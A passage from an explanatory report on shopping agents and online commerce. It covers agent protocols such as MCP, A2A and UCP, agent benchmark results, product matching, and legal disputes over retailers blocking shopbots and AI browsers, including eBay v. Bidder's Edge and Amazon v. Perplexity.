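| Sedan | Bus | Fail | Neither term includes the other |

The program looked for a match for every output the buyer wanted and used the worst match as the overall grade for outputs. It also checked that the buyer could supply every input the seller needed, and used the grade for inputs to break ties.

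Grading was partly meant to discourage exaggeration. A seller that advertised itself as a provider of everything would match most requests, but rank below sellers with more precise descriptions. Grading worked less well against small exaggerations. A dealer that sold only station wagons could advertise "car" and get an exact match for a request for a sedan. Paolucci and colleagues thought this dealer would do better to advertise station wagons, since it would otherwise attract unsuitable requests. But a seller can turn down a program's request with almost no effort, and some buyers might settle for a station wagon.

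Sellers could also leave services out of their descriptions. The bookseller could let other programs both browse its database and buy from it, but advertise only buying. Requesters who wanted to browse without buying would then not find it. Shopbots mostly browse, so a seller that didn't want to be compared with others could keep shopbots away even though its description was accurate.

In *Importing the Semantic Web in UDDI*, Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues (2002) showed how to store DAML-S profiles in UDDI records so that the registry could match services by meaning. Burstein and McDermott (2005) expected semantic descriptions to soon support personal agents for comparison shopping and travel planning. W3C published OWL-S in 2004 as a proposal from its members but never made it a standard. Other groups promoted rival languages.

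In 2006, when Shadbolt and colleagues blamed the lack of agents on missing standards, a detailed language for describing services already existed, but few businesses had used it. Better standards would not necessarily have changed this. A shop would have had to write a formal description of its ordering process for agents that hardly existed, and developers had little reason to build agents while so few shops had written one.

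### Protocols for language models

Interest in agent protocols revived once language models could operate other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects a model to outside tools. A server lists its tools, giving each a name, a formal specification of its inputs, and a description in ordinary language. The model reads the descriptions and chooses which tool to call. This resembles WSDL, except that the model does some of the reading a programmer used to do. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026), the apps inside ChatGPT run on MCP.

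Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets separately built agents pass tasks to one another. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and address. A2A is closer to FIPA's work, but it defines the state of the task, such as "working" or "completed", rather than the agent's beliefs and intentions.

Neither protocol is specific to shopping. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, along with a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. The seller provides a product feed and accepts standard messages for opening, updating, completing or cancelling a checkout. The seller receives the buyer's payment as a token with limits on its use.

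Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Handa and Gupta (2026), in *Under the Hood*, argue that without it, businesses have to build a separate connection for every place where people shop. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, calculates that fifty retailers and fifty AI shopping services would need 2,500 connections. If they all used one protocol, each would implement it once, for a total of 100 implementations.

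### Buying the camera through UCP

Suppose that Shop B has adopted UCP and that the owner's agent knows the shop's web address. The agent requests a file called the *profile*, which every participating business keeps at the same path on its site, `/.well-known/ucp`. Shop B's profile, somewhat shortened, might look like this:

```
{
  "ucp": {
    "version": "2026-08-25",
    "supported_versions": {
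      "2026-01-23": "https://shopb.example/.well-known/ucp/2026-01-23"
    },
    "services": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping": [
        {"transport": "rest", "endpoint": "https://shopb.example/ucp"}
      ]
    },
    "capabilities": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping.catalog.search": [{"version": "2026-08-25"}],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout": [{"version": "2026-08-25"}],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.fulfillment": [
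        {"version": "2026-08-25", "extends": "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout"}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

A *capability* is something a service declares it can do, such as search or checkout. An *extension* adds to a capability. For example, the fulfilment extension adds delivery to checkout. The *transport* is the method of sending messages, which can be REST (ordinary web requests), MCP, A2A, or an embedded version of the shop's own checkout page.

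UCP versions are named by date, and the agent should pick the latest one that both sides support. The dates have to match exactly, so an agent that supported only version 2026-04-08 could not deal with Shop B through UCP, even though that date falls between the two versions Shop B supports.

**Finding shared capabilities.** The company that runs the agent also has a profile, and the agent includes the profile's address in every request. Shop B compares the two profiles and keeps the capabilities that appear in both at the same version. Shop B's full profile also includes discounts and an instalment plan from an outside finance company.

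| Capability | Shop B | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue search | 2026-08-25 | 2026-08-25 | Active |
| Checkout | 2026-08-25 | 2026-08-25 | Active |
| Fulfilment (extends checkout) | 2026-08-25 | 2026-08-25 | Active |
| Discounts (extends checkout) | 2026-08-25 | Not supported | Dropped |
| Instalments (extends checkout) | 2026-03-01 | 2026-06-01 | Dropped, no shared version |

If the two sides had not shared checkout, fulfilment would also have been removed, because it extends checkout. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol specification, the shop repeats this check until every remaining extension has a capability to extend. If no capabilities are left, the shop returns an error, preferably with a link to its ordinary website so the owner can continue by hand.

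The specification calls this process negotiation, but nobody bargains over the price. One of its examples involves a discount code that the parties have already negotiated elsewhere.

**Searching the catalogue.** The agent then sends a search request:

```
{
  "query": "Example camera with two-year warranty",
  "context": {"address_country": "GB"},
  "filters": {"price": {"max": 50000}}
}
```

The price limit is in pence, so it means £500. The query is ordinary text, and Shop B decides how to interpret it. The reply gives each product's title, description, price, options and availability in standard fields. UCP does not impose a single product classification. The sample reply in Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog* puts a running shoe in three categories, one each from Google's, Shopify's and the merchant's own schemes, and labels each category with its scheme.

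Warranties are only partly formal. In the draft specification, a shop can attach a "warranty" policy to all its products or to particular ones, and the most specific policy applies. If Shop B gives one year's cover on everything and two years' on this camera, the agent can work out which policy governs the camera without reading either. But the only part a shop must always supply is a description in ordinary language, which the agent has to read to learn how long the cover lasts and who provides it.

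**Checking out.** The agent opens a checkout with the camera's identifier and a quantity of one. Shop B replies with the status `incomplete`, because it doesn't have a delivery address yet. When the agent supplies one, the shop returns these totals:

| Item | Amount in pence |
|---|---|
| Subtotal | 39500 |
| Tax | 7900 |
| Delivery | 900 |
| Total | 48300 |

The shop calculates the full price, £483, and gives it to the agent, which does not need to know the tax rate or the delivery charge. However, to compare full prices, an agent may have to open a checkout at every shop and give each one an address.

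The status is now `ready_for_complete`. The agent sends a final message with a payment token, and Shop B charges the card through its payment provider. In Handa and Gupta's demonstration, each request to the checkout carries a unique key. If the connection fails and the agent sends the same request again, the shop can recognise the key and avoid selling the agent's owner a second camera.

The purchase may stop before this point. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, explains that the status `requires_escalation` means the buyer has to finish on the merchant's own site. An agent may not be able to predict this. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, a developer reports that a checkout was "ineligible for completion via API". The developer had compared several merchants' profiles, but their capabilities looked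 identical and nothing seemed to indicate whether an agent was allowed to complete a purchase. A shop that declares a capability therefore has the software for it, but may not let this agent use it.

### Finding the shop

The agent in this example already knew Shop B's address. UCP has no registry of shops, so an agent needs someone else's index to find out who sells cameras or which vendors ship outside the US.

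Companies now provide such indexes. According to Shopify's *Global Catalog extension*, an agent can search products from all Shopify merchants and from some outside Shopify. Google draws on Merchant Center, where sellers submit their product data. These services do the job of a middle agent, but each belongs to a company that decides whom to include. UCP's specification is meant to let any agent approach any business without registering first, but a business needs a Merchant Center account and eligible products to sell through Google's version. Rijo (2026) reports in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that US merchants selected by Google can choose UCP features in Merchant Center, while merchants in Canada and Australia have to wait until 2027.

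### Old and new standards compared

| Standard | What it describes formally | What it leaves open | Who governs it | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQML and FIPA | Purpose and order of messages | The vocabulary of each trade | FIPA, under the IEEE Computer Society since 2005 | Mostly research |
| SOAP, WSDL and UDDI | Message formats, operations, business listings | What an operation is for | The standards bodies W3C and OASIS | Business systems; no public UDDI registry since 2006 |
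| OWL-S | What a service needs, produces and changes, and its steps | The ontologies its terms come from | Its research group; never a W3C standard | Mostly research |
| MCP | Names and inputs of tools | What each tool does, described in text | A Linux Foundation body, since December 2025 | ChatGPT's apps, Shopify's shops |
| A2A | Messages and the state of a task | What each skill involves, described in text | The Linux Foundation, since June 2025 | Rare among shops with UCP |
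| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Product feed, checkout and payment token | The wording of product descriptions | OpenAI and Stripe, its creators | Introduced for purchases in ChatGPT |
| UCP | Capabilities, versions, checkout states and totals | Search queries, product descriptions, most policy terms | A council of companies | Mostly Shopify's shops |

OWL-S and UCP take nearly opposite approaches. With OWL-S, a program was supposed to work out what an unfamiliar service did from a logical description. UCP gives fixed names to a few things that most shops do. An agent doesn't have to infer what `checkout` means, because its developer has read the specification and written code for it. So a UCP agent is still handcrafted in that respect, but for checkouts in general rather than for one shop. Where shops differ, in their products and promises, UCP mostly uses text and relies on the agent to understand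 it.

The new commercial protocols also come from companies that have something to sell through them. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) reported in April 2026 that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined the five founding companies on its Tech Council. FIPA and the OWL-S group never had this many large retailers and payment companies behind them. But joining the council doesn't oblige a company to open its own shop to other companies' agents.

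### Who has adopted UCP

Counts of the sites that use UCP differ widely. PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* describes a scan of more than 3 million websites that had found 26 by May 2026. For the same month, *The state of agentic commerce* (2026) counts 5,258 verified declarations of support just for UCP over MCP. The scan's method may explain much of the gap. It used PublicWWW, which searches the source code of web pages, and a shop can have a UCP profile without mentioning it on any of its pages.

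Most of the adoption comes from a decision by Shopify. *UCP profile*, a guide from Lumar, which sells website analysis, reports that Shopify turned UCP on by default for every store on 17 June 2026. Shopify has since added the August version to its shops' profiles. As with the plugins that add schema.org markup, a shop owner may have adopted the standard without knowing it exists. The number of profiles is therefore a poor measure of how many merchants want agents as customers, and it doesn't measure how many purchases agents complete.

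Lumar also found no public profile at Target, Walmart, Wayfair or Etsy, all of which helped to develop UCP. It checked only 12 sites in August, but these four are the most informative. According to Rijo, Target and Walmart had already enabled checkout in Google's AI services on the day of the launch. They seem to have been willing to sell through a partner's agent, but not to publish a profile that any agent could use. The lack of a standard was clearly not what stopped these retailers.

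### Several protocols at once

UCP's backers argue that without a shared protocol, every platform communicates differently. But by late 2026 there were several shared protocols, including UCP, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page offer its functions directly to an assistant in the browser. PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies adding support for WebMCP. In June, Soden and Walker (2026), in *well-known MCP Commerce Profile*, had proposed another file in which a business could describe itself to agents. Developers may now have to handle different protocols, much as they once had to handle different page layouts.

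The usual reply is that the protocols are designed to coexist. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes them as layers of a stack and advises merchants not to wait for a single winner. This holds for some combinations. UCP messages can travel over MCP or A2A. Shopify, which already supported UCP, has also extended WebMCP to its checkout (Southern, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, 2026), so a shop doesn't have to choose between those two.

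That answer is weaker for UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which both define how to open, update and complete a checkout. Even within UCP, an agent and a store need a common transport. In the May count of more than 5,000 stores, only 47 offered REST and two offered A2A, so an agent that could use only REST would have missed almost all of them.

Still, a few protocols are much easier to support than thousands of separate sites. If fifty shops and fifty agents all supported three protocols, they would need 300 implementations. That is three times as many as with one protocol, but far fewer than the 2,500 needed to connect each agent to each shop separately. A company like Shopify can also do the work once for all its merchants. A shop that runs its own software has to do the work itself or choose which agents to leave out.

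Extensions add more variety, because any company can define a UCP capability under its own domain name without asking a central authority. The agent's software has to check that the definition comes from that domain, which the specification describes as a guarantee of "provenance, not trust". Shop C, the auction site in the camera example, would need an extension because UCP's standard shopping capabilities do not include bidding. It could define how to register, bid and pay. But if an agent's developer did not know about the extension, the agent's profile would not list it, and Shop C would exclude bidding when it compared that profile with its own.

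## What language models change in reading unfamiliar shops

Even if a protocol leaves out Shop C's auctions, a person who has never used Shop C's website can still find the search box, read the terms and place a bid. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, now let programs do much the same.

### From the page to an action

*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a cycle of perception, reasoning and action. The agent captures the current page, works out what is there, and chooses the action most likely to advance its task. It then captures the page again, which also shows whether the action worked.

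The agent can capture a page as a screenshot or as an *accessibility tree*, the outline of headings, links, buttons and form fields that browsers build for screen readers. Part of the tree for Shop A's home page might look like this:

```
[12] searchbox "Search our shop"
[13] button "Go"
[14] link "Cameras"
[15] link "Delivery and guarantees"
```

Suppose the owner wants the camera with two years' cover against faults. The model outputs an instruction to type the camera's name into element 12 and, on the next turn, one to click element 13. Browser software carries out each instruction and returns the tree of the new page. On the product page the model finds "£480" and "two-year guarantee", and it may open link 15 to check that the guarantee covers faults. It can save the offer in its notes before going on to Shop B.

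A language model has learned enough about shops and products to work without most of what people had to write for ShopBot, namely its domain descriptions and its code for extracting prices. It can also browse by category if a shop has no search form, and read product descriptions that run over several lines.

ShopBot reused what it had learned about a shop, whereas a language-model agent usually interprets each page from scratch. A redesign is therefore less likely to break the agent than to break a wrapper, but someone has to pay to run the model on every visit.

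The model still needs handwritten software to operate the browser, keep notes and check results. This software can matter more than extra training. In a test of product comparison, *RealWorldShop* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 62 per cent of the time with only a prompt, 69 per cent after further training, and 85 per cent when the full supporting software was added to the trained model. Unlike a wrapper, such software does not have to be specific to one shop.

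### Four shops and 91 tasks

Most shopping benchmarks use a single shop, so they don't test whether an agent can handle data that differs between shops. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) has four simulated electronics shops with different layouts and categories. Their 4,421 offers come from real shops' pages, and the descriptions range from 15 to over 14,000 characters.

The 91 tasks include finding every offer for a certain processor, the cheapest Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus, and processors that fit a given motherboard. A search counts as complete only if the agent returns all the right offers and no others. The table shows completion rates for the March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and for Qwen 3.6 Plus, a cheaper model.

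| Task group | GPT-5.4, tree | GPT-5.4, tree and notes | GPT-5.4, screenshots only | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tree and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific products | 69% | 65% | 64% | 69% |
| Cheapest product | 54% | 63% | 37% | 54% |
| Vague requirements | 64% | 55% | 36% | 44% |
| Cart and checkout | 100% | 100% | 79% | 86% |
| Whole purchase, from search to payment | 63% | 75% | 25% | 75% |

GPT-5.4 used the basket and checkout of unfamiliar shops without failing when it had the accessibility tree. It had more trouble choosing what to put in the basket. The strict scoring understates how well it searched, since an agent that finds four of five offers fails the task. In searches for specific products with the tree alone, 90 per cent of the offers it returned were correct, and it found 80 per cent of the correct offers. But an owner who asks for the cheapest offer usually wants one answer, and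 pays more if the agent narrowly misses it.

The groups are small. Only eight tasks cover a whole purchase, so one task moves the rate by 12.5 percentage points. Later models may also do better, as GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4.1.

With the tree alone, GPT-5.4 took an average of 25 steps, 128 seconds and $0.40 per task. Qwen with notes cost $0.12 but took 321 seconds. Screenshots were a poor substitute for the tree. With screenshots alone, Qwen completed almost no tasks and often clicked repeatedly on an element that was no longer there.

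Buying several items together adds another difficulty, because the best choice for one item depends on the others. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) sets 291 tasks with budgets and coupons. The best of the 22 configurations it tested succeeded on 61.2 per cent of them.

### The same shops through four interfaces

WebMall's shops also made it possible to test how much an agent gains when shops provide something better than web pages. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared four ways of reaching the same products:

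- *HTML.* The agent browses each shop's ordinary pages.
- *Crawled index.* A search engine collects the pages in advance and strips out the markup and menus, and the agent searches what is left. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- *MCP.* Each shop offers functions for search, basket and checkout, with its own names and its own format for results.
- *NLWeb.* Each shop answers questions in ordinary language and returns its results in schema.org terms. Microsoft proposed this interface, which builds on MCP.

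The results are averages over GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2025. F1 is the same as the F-measure for ontology matching. Tokens are the fragments of text that model providers charge for.

| Interface | Tasks completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Crawled index | 68% | 0.77 | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |
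| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The comparison between MCP and NLWeb comes closest to testing whether a shared vocabulary helps. Both interfaces used the same underlying search method, but only NLWeb's shops described their products in the same terms. F1 was just 0.01 higher with NLWeb, so the models could evidently handle four different sets of field names.

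The shared terms saved tokens, though how many depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 used about five times as many tokens with MCP as with NLWeb, and GPT-5 about twice as many. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini used almost the same number with both.

Some of HTML's lower score may come from worse search results rather than trouble reading pages, because the HTML agent used the shops' own search boxes while the other three used a search by meaning that the researchers had built. The gap also varied by task. When the task was to find a specific product, HTML's F1 was 0.77 and the others' at least 0.90, but when it was to find the cheapest product, HTML scored 0.61 and NLWeb 0.60.

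Elnaffar and Rashidi kept the interface the same and changed the pages. They built two versions of one shop with the same products, prices and stock. In the baseline, the product data was inside JavaScript. The "agent-ready" version added schema.org-style data and explicit labels for buttons and other controls. In 300 runs with three 2025 models, agents fully succeeded in 89.3 per cent of runs on the agent-ready shop and 49.3 per cent on the baseline. They took an average of 6.49 steps on the agent-ready shop, compared with 9.31 on the baseline.

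The improvement came mainly from extracting product details and comparing products. If partial successes count, the gap shrinks to 91.3 against 78 per cent. The agent-ready shop also had clearer product information and extra pages of evidence, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better-organised data from that of more data. It also tested only one shop, and the researchers designed both versions of it.

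### Same product or near miss

Comparing prices makes sense only if the offers are for the same product. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026), in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, explain why this is hard to tell from product names. A program has to ignore large differences in wording, since "PS5" and "PlayStation 5" are the same console, but notice small differences in numbers, since "128GB" and "256GB" indicate different products.

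Two catalogues of a million offers each have a trillion possible pairs, so a matching program starts with a cheap filter and compares only the likely pairs in detail. Suppose an owner wants an "Example Mark II, body only" and three shops offer these:

- "Example Mk 2 camera body", which is the right product
- "Example Mark II with 18–55 mm lens", a bundle
- "Example Mark III, body only", a different model

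A filter that counts shared words favours the Mark III, which has almost the same name, and may discard the Mk 2. A filter that compares meanings will probably keep the Mk 2, but also the Mark III, since the two cameras have nearly everything in common. Karapiperis and colleagues found that combining the two filters consistently kept the most true matches, or close to the most.

Small language models that read both descriptions together gave a good balance of accuracy and speed for the detailed comparison. Large models could be more accurate, but they cost considerably more. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) describes asking a large model for reasons why two descriptions might match, then for reasons why they might not, and finally for a decision. In its example, both products are from Panasonic, but one is a Lumix camera and the other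 is a phone.

Shopping agents still make mistakes of this kind. Steiner and colleagues classified 729 products that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had wrongly included in their answers. The products were typically close to what the task asked for, and about a quarter broke one specific requirement, such as memory size. Agents chose a kit of several memory modules when the task called for a single module of the same capacity, or a special edition when it called for the standard one. They sometimes treated "more than" as "equal to". Cart and checkout tasks usually failed because the agent chose the wrong variant.

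Ordinary code could catch some of these errors. Once the model has extracted a price or a memory size, a program can check it against the owner's limit before anything goes into the basket. Where shops provide a shared product number, that is better. When Peeters and colleagues built WebMall, they used GTINs and manufacturers' part numbers to group offers for the same product.

### What the page never gave

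An agent running GPT-5 completed 42 per cent of the tasks in *Online Mind2Web*, which tests agents on live websites of many kinds. This figure is hard to interpret. An agent may fail because it makes a mistake, the site blocks it, or the site doesn't give the information it needs.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by keeping the task fixed and varying the merchant. It rates each of the buyer's requirements as *determinate* if the merchant's own pages settle it, *indeterminate* if the pages are readable but don't settle it, and *unknown* if the agent could not read them.

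In one case, an agent had to book a resort within a fixed budget. The page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so even after reading everything, the agent couldn't tell whether the stay was within the budget. It could still decline because the resort's cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the buyer's requirement. In another case, an airline promised cancellation within 24 hours without penalty on one page but excluded part of the fare from refunds on another.

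The researchers then applied fixed rules to the pages of 330 online merchants, most of them retailers. The full price was determinate at only 18 and indeterminate at 178, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41. The other 134 were unknown.

The figure of 18 is probably too low. The rules did not allow a program to look up a tax rate, which an agent with the delivery address could often do. When an AI model checked a sample of the rules' verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with only 57 per cent of the failures. Where it disagreed, it was often because the page did contain the term. Still, better reading would not have produced the resort's missing figure. The agent would have needed another source, such as a tax table, the resort's staff or the checkout page.

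Structured data does not necessarily help, either. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a returns policy can be machine-readable and still ambiguous, as in "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply". When a tax field is missing, a wrapper returns nothing, but a language model can fill in a plausible guess, which is worse if nobody notices. In Steiner and colleagues' tests, 77 of the 729 wrong inclusions were classed as "missing product info", which suggests the agents often accepted a product whose listing didn't show that it qualified.

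### The camera again

Going by these experiments, an agent with a current language model would do much better on the three camera offers than the crude shopbot that recommended Shop C.

| Kind of difference | Now largely handled | Still causes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Reading Shop A's HTML and Shop B's JSON | Details that appear only in a picture |
| Structure | Finding Shop A's single price and adding up Shop B's three amounts | Finding every relevant offer in several large catalogues |
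| Meaning | Recognising that "two-year guarantee" and "24-month warranty" can mean the same cover, and that Shop C's "guarantee" is a refund | Variants, bundles and small differences in price |
| Procedure | Filling a basket and paying at Shop A | Getting an account key for Shop B, and deciding whether to bid at Shop C |

The agent should get £480 for Shop A and £483 for Shop B. The difference is less than 1 per cent, and Steiner and colleagues needed a separate category for choices that were only slightly too expensive. An agent that does the sums in code is less likely to make that mistake.

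If Shop B's file left out the delivery charge, the agent could not know that the total was £483, however well it read the file. Better reading also doesn't remove the obstacles to buying at Shops B and C.

### Whether shared standards still matter

Fasli expected the Semantic Web and web services to remove the shopbots' technical limits. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) argues instead that the Semantic Web required people to agree on meanings in advance, whereas language models interpret content when they retrieve it and need no predefined schema.

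The interface tests give this argument considerable support. The crawled index did best overall, even though shops only had to let the crawler in. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) attributes the Semantic Web's difficulties mainly to incentives, because annotation was expensive and no business model covered the cost. Using a language model to read ordinary pages shifts the cost from the shop to whoever runs the agent, who has a reason to pay it.

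WebMall's offers, however, came from shops that had marked up the title, description, price and currency with schema.org terms. Peeters and colleagues discarded offers missing any of these, so WebMall is not a clean test of a web without standards. Shops with messier data could be harder to read.

Cost is one reason for shops to keep providing structured data. An owner who is buying a £480 camera will hardly notice $0.40 for a search. A free comparison service with a million such searches a day would pay $400,000 a day, so it has a strong reason to prefer a cheaper interface. But the crawled index, which needed no shared vocabulary, was as cheap as NLWeb, so most of the saving seems to come from not browsing page by page. An index goes out of date, though, so an agent would still have to check the price with the shop before buying.

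Reliability is a stronger reason to standardise some facts than others. A model can usually recognise a warranty under any name, so a standard word for it adds little. It can't reliably tell whether two vague titles refer to the same variant, but a product number would often show whether they do. A field for the full price would also help if shops filled it in.

Better reading helps least when an owner later has to prove what the shop promised. At the four merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined in detail, the only evidence of the terms before purchase was the agent's record of what it had read, which a merchant could dispute. If the merchant had signed the offer in an agreed format, the buyer could show that the merchant had committed to those terms, though not that it would honour them. This requires a standard for signing offers and a merchant willing to sign, but not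 an ontology of everything the merchant sells.

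## Why shops shut agents out or let them in

Some shops refuse to serve agents even though they publish prices that any program can read. One reason is that comparing prices alone leaves out everything else a shop provides. Ignoring tax, suppose two shops each buy a camera for £400. The first spends £30 per camera on expert advice and easy returns, and charges £455. The second spends £5 and charges £430. Each makes £25 per camera. A customer who thinks the better service is worth £40 should buy from the first shop, but a shopbot that sorts by price ranks the second shop first. To match that price, the first shop would have to charge £430 and make nothing. If it blocks the shopbot instead, it probably loses few sales, because most of the customers it turns away were unlikely to choose it over a cheaper shop.

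Advertising gives large shops another reason to shut agents out. Brands pay them for prominent places in search results, and according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), bots are less susceptible than people to advertisements. Even if an agent weighed advice and returns perfectly, which would resolve the first shop's complaint about price, large shops could still lose this advertising money.

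### BargainFinder and Jango

Doorenbos and colleagues tested BargainFinder at eight music stores. It failed at five, three of which had blocked it. Blocking therefore caused more of the failures than unreadable data did, though eight stores are a very small sample. Menczer and colleagues write that the retailers blocked BargainFinder because they did not want to compete on price.

Stores could easily block it because all its queries came from one central site, whose address they could recognise. Jango's requests came from the shopper's own browser, so a store could not block them by address without also blocking the customer. That solved the access problem, but an independent shopbot also needed an income.

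### What happens when sellers pay

A comparison site that shows only sellers who pay, as mySimon and DealTime did, can sort its results honestly and still mislead shoppers, because the fee affects which sellers join.

Suppose a comparison site takes 5 per cent of each sale. One shop sells a camera for £460 and makes £15 before the fee, while another sells it for £480 and makes £35. The first shop would owe the site £23 and lose £8 on every sale. The second would owe £24 and still make £11. If only the second shop joins, the site will show £480 as the lowest price. The first shop could join and break even by charging about £468, but its customers would be paying for the comparison. Menczer and colleagues list higher prices and limited choice among the hidden costs of relying on sellers for revenue.

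The same problem may return with language-model agents. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes a survey in which 80 per cent of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. If the company behind an agent earns more from some sellers than from others, it has a reason to favour the sellers that pay more, however well its model reads the offers.

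### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

The best-known early court case about this kind of access involved Bidder's Edge, a website where people could search more than a hundred auction sites at once. eBay's auctions made up about 69 per cent of the items in the Bidder's Edge database.

In 1999 eBay let Bidder's Edge search its site for 90 days while the two companies discussed a licence, but they could not agree on how the searching should be done. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user ran a search, which would reduce the load and keep the results current. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl eBay regularly and store the listings, so that its own searches would be faster and it could alert users to changes. When the talks failed and Bidder's Edge kept crawling, eBay blocked its IP addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through proxy servers with other addresses.

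eBay sued in December 1999. Its claims included computer fraud, trademark dilution and *trespass to chattels*, which means interfering with someone else's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. In May 2000 Judge Ronald Whyte, of the federal district court in northern California, granted a preliminary injunction on the trespass claim. Bidder's Edge was sending about 100,000 requests a day. By eBay's count, this was at most 1.53 per cent of all the requests it received. Whyte reasoned that if the court allowed this, other companies would probably start crawling too, and together they could overload the site.

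The injunction barred Bidder's Edge from using automated queries to copy eBay's auction database without written permission. Bidder's Edge could still compare auctions, but comparing millions of listings was hardly practical without automated queries. It closed in early 2001, and the companies settled before an appeals court could rule. In 2003 the Supreme Court of California narrowed this kind of claim in *Intel v. Hamidi*, a case about unwanted email. The court required the owner of a computer system to show actual or threatened harm to the system, so objecting to the messages themselves was not enough.

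### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon. Judge Smith explains in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), that the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. As with Jango, the requests to the shop come from the user's own browser.

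Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's agents in its store. They disagreed mainly about the *user-agent string*, a label that a browser sends to each website. Perplexity chose not to use the label to show when the Assistant was active. Such a label would have let Amazon block the Assistant. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the label to get past Amazon's block.

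Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon argued trespassing with code was as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick, and that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, after indicating at a hearing that it was a close call. The court found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the injunction on hold, then vacated it on 4 August.

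The appeals court reasoned mainly that both laws apply to a person who accesses a computer. In its view, the user accessed Amazon's computers and the Assistant was a tool for doing so. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the court did not think this alone meant that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers. The court also followed the rule that judges should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It noted that Amazon's interpretation might expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

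The ruling covers only these facts and these two laws, and the court left open whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. The ruling also does not prevent Amazon from regulating its customers' access through its terms of service. The law firm Pearl Cohen therefore expects future disputes to be mainly about contracts.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). By early December 2026, no later step had been reported. Perplexity was free of the injunction, but no court had finally decided whether Amazon's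 terms can keep Comet out.

### Retailers' rules in late 2026

Amazon was still free to refuse agents after it lost the injunction. The evening before it filed the amended complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon was still blocking outside agents in early December, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

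Amazon also has its own shopping agents. One of them, Buy for Me, can complete purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. The consultant Scot Wingo told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be the "front door" of online shopping, not the back end.

Walmart announced an Agent Gateway on 21 October, starting with a test version for companies and developers. It planned to add Agent Profiles in November, which would let customers approve every order or cap an agent's spending, for example at $50, $100 or $200. The agent never receives the customer's card details. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

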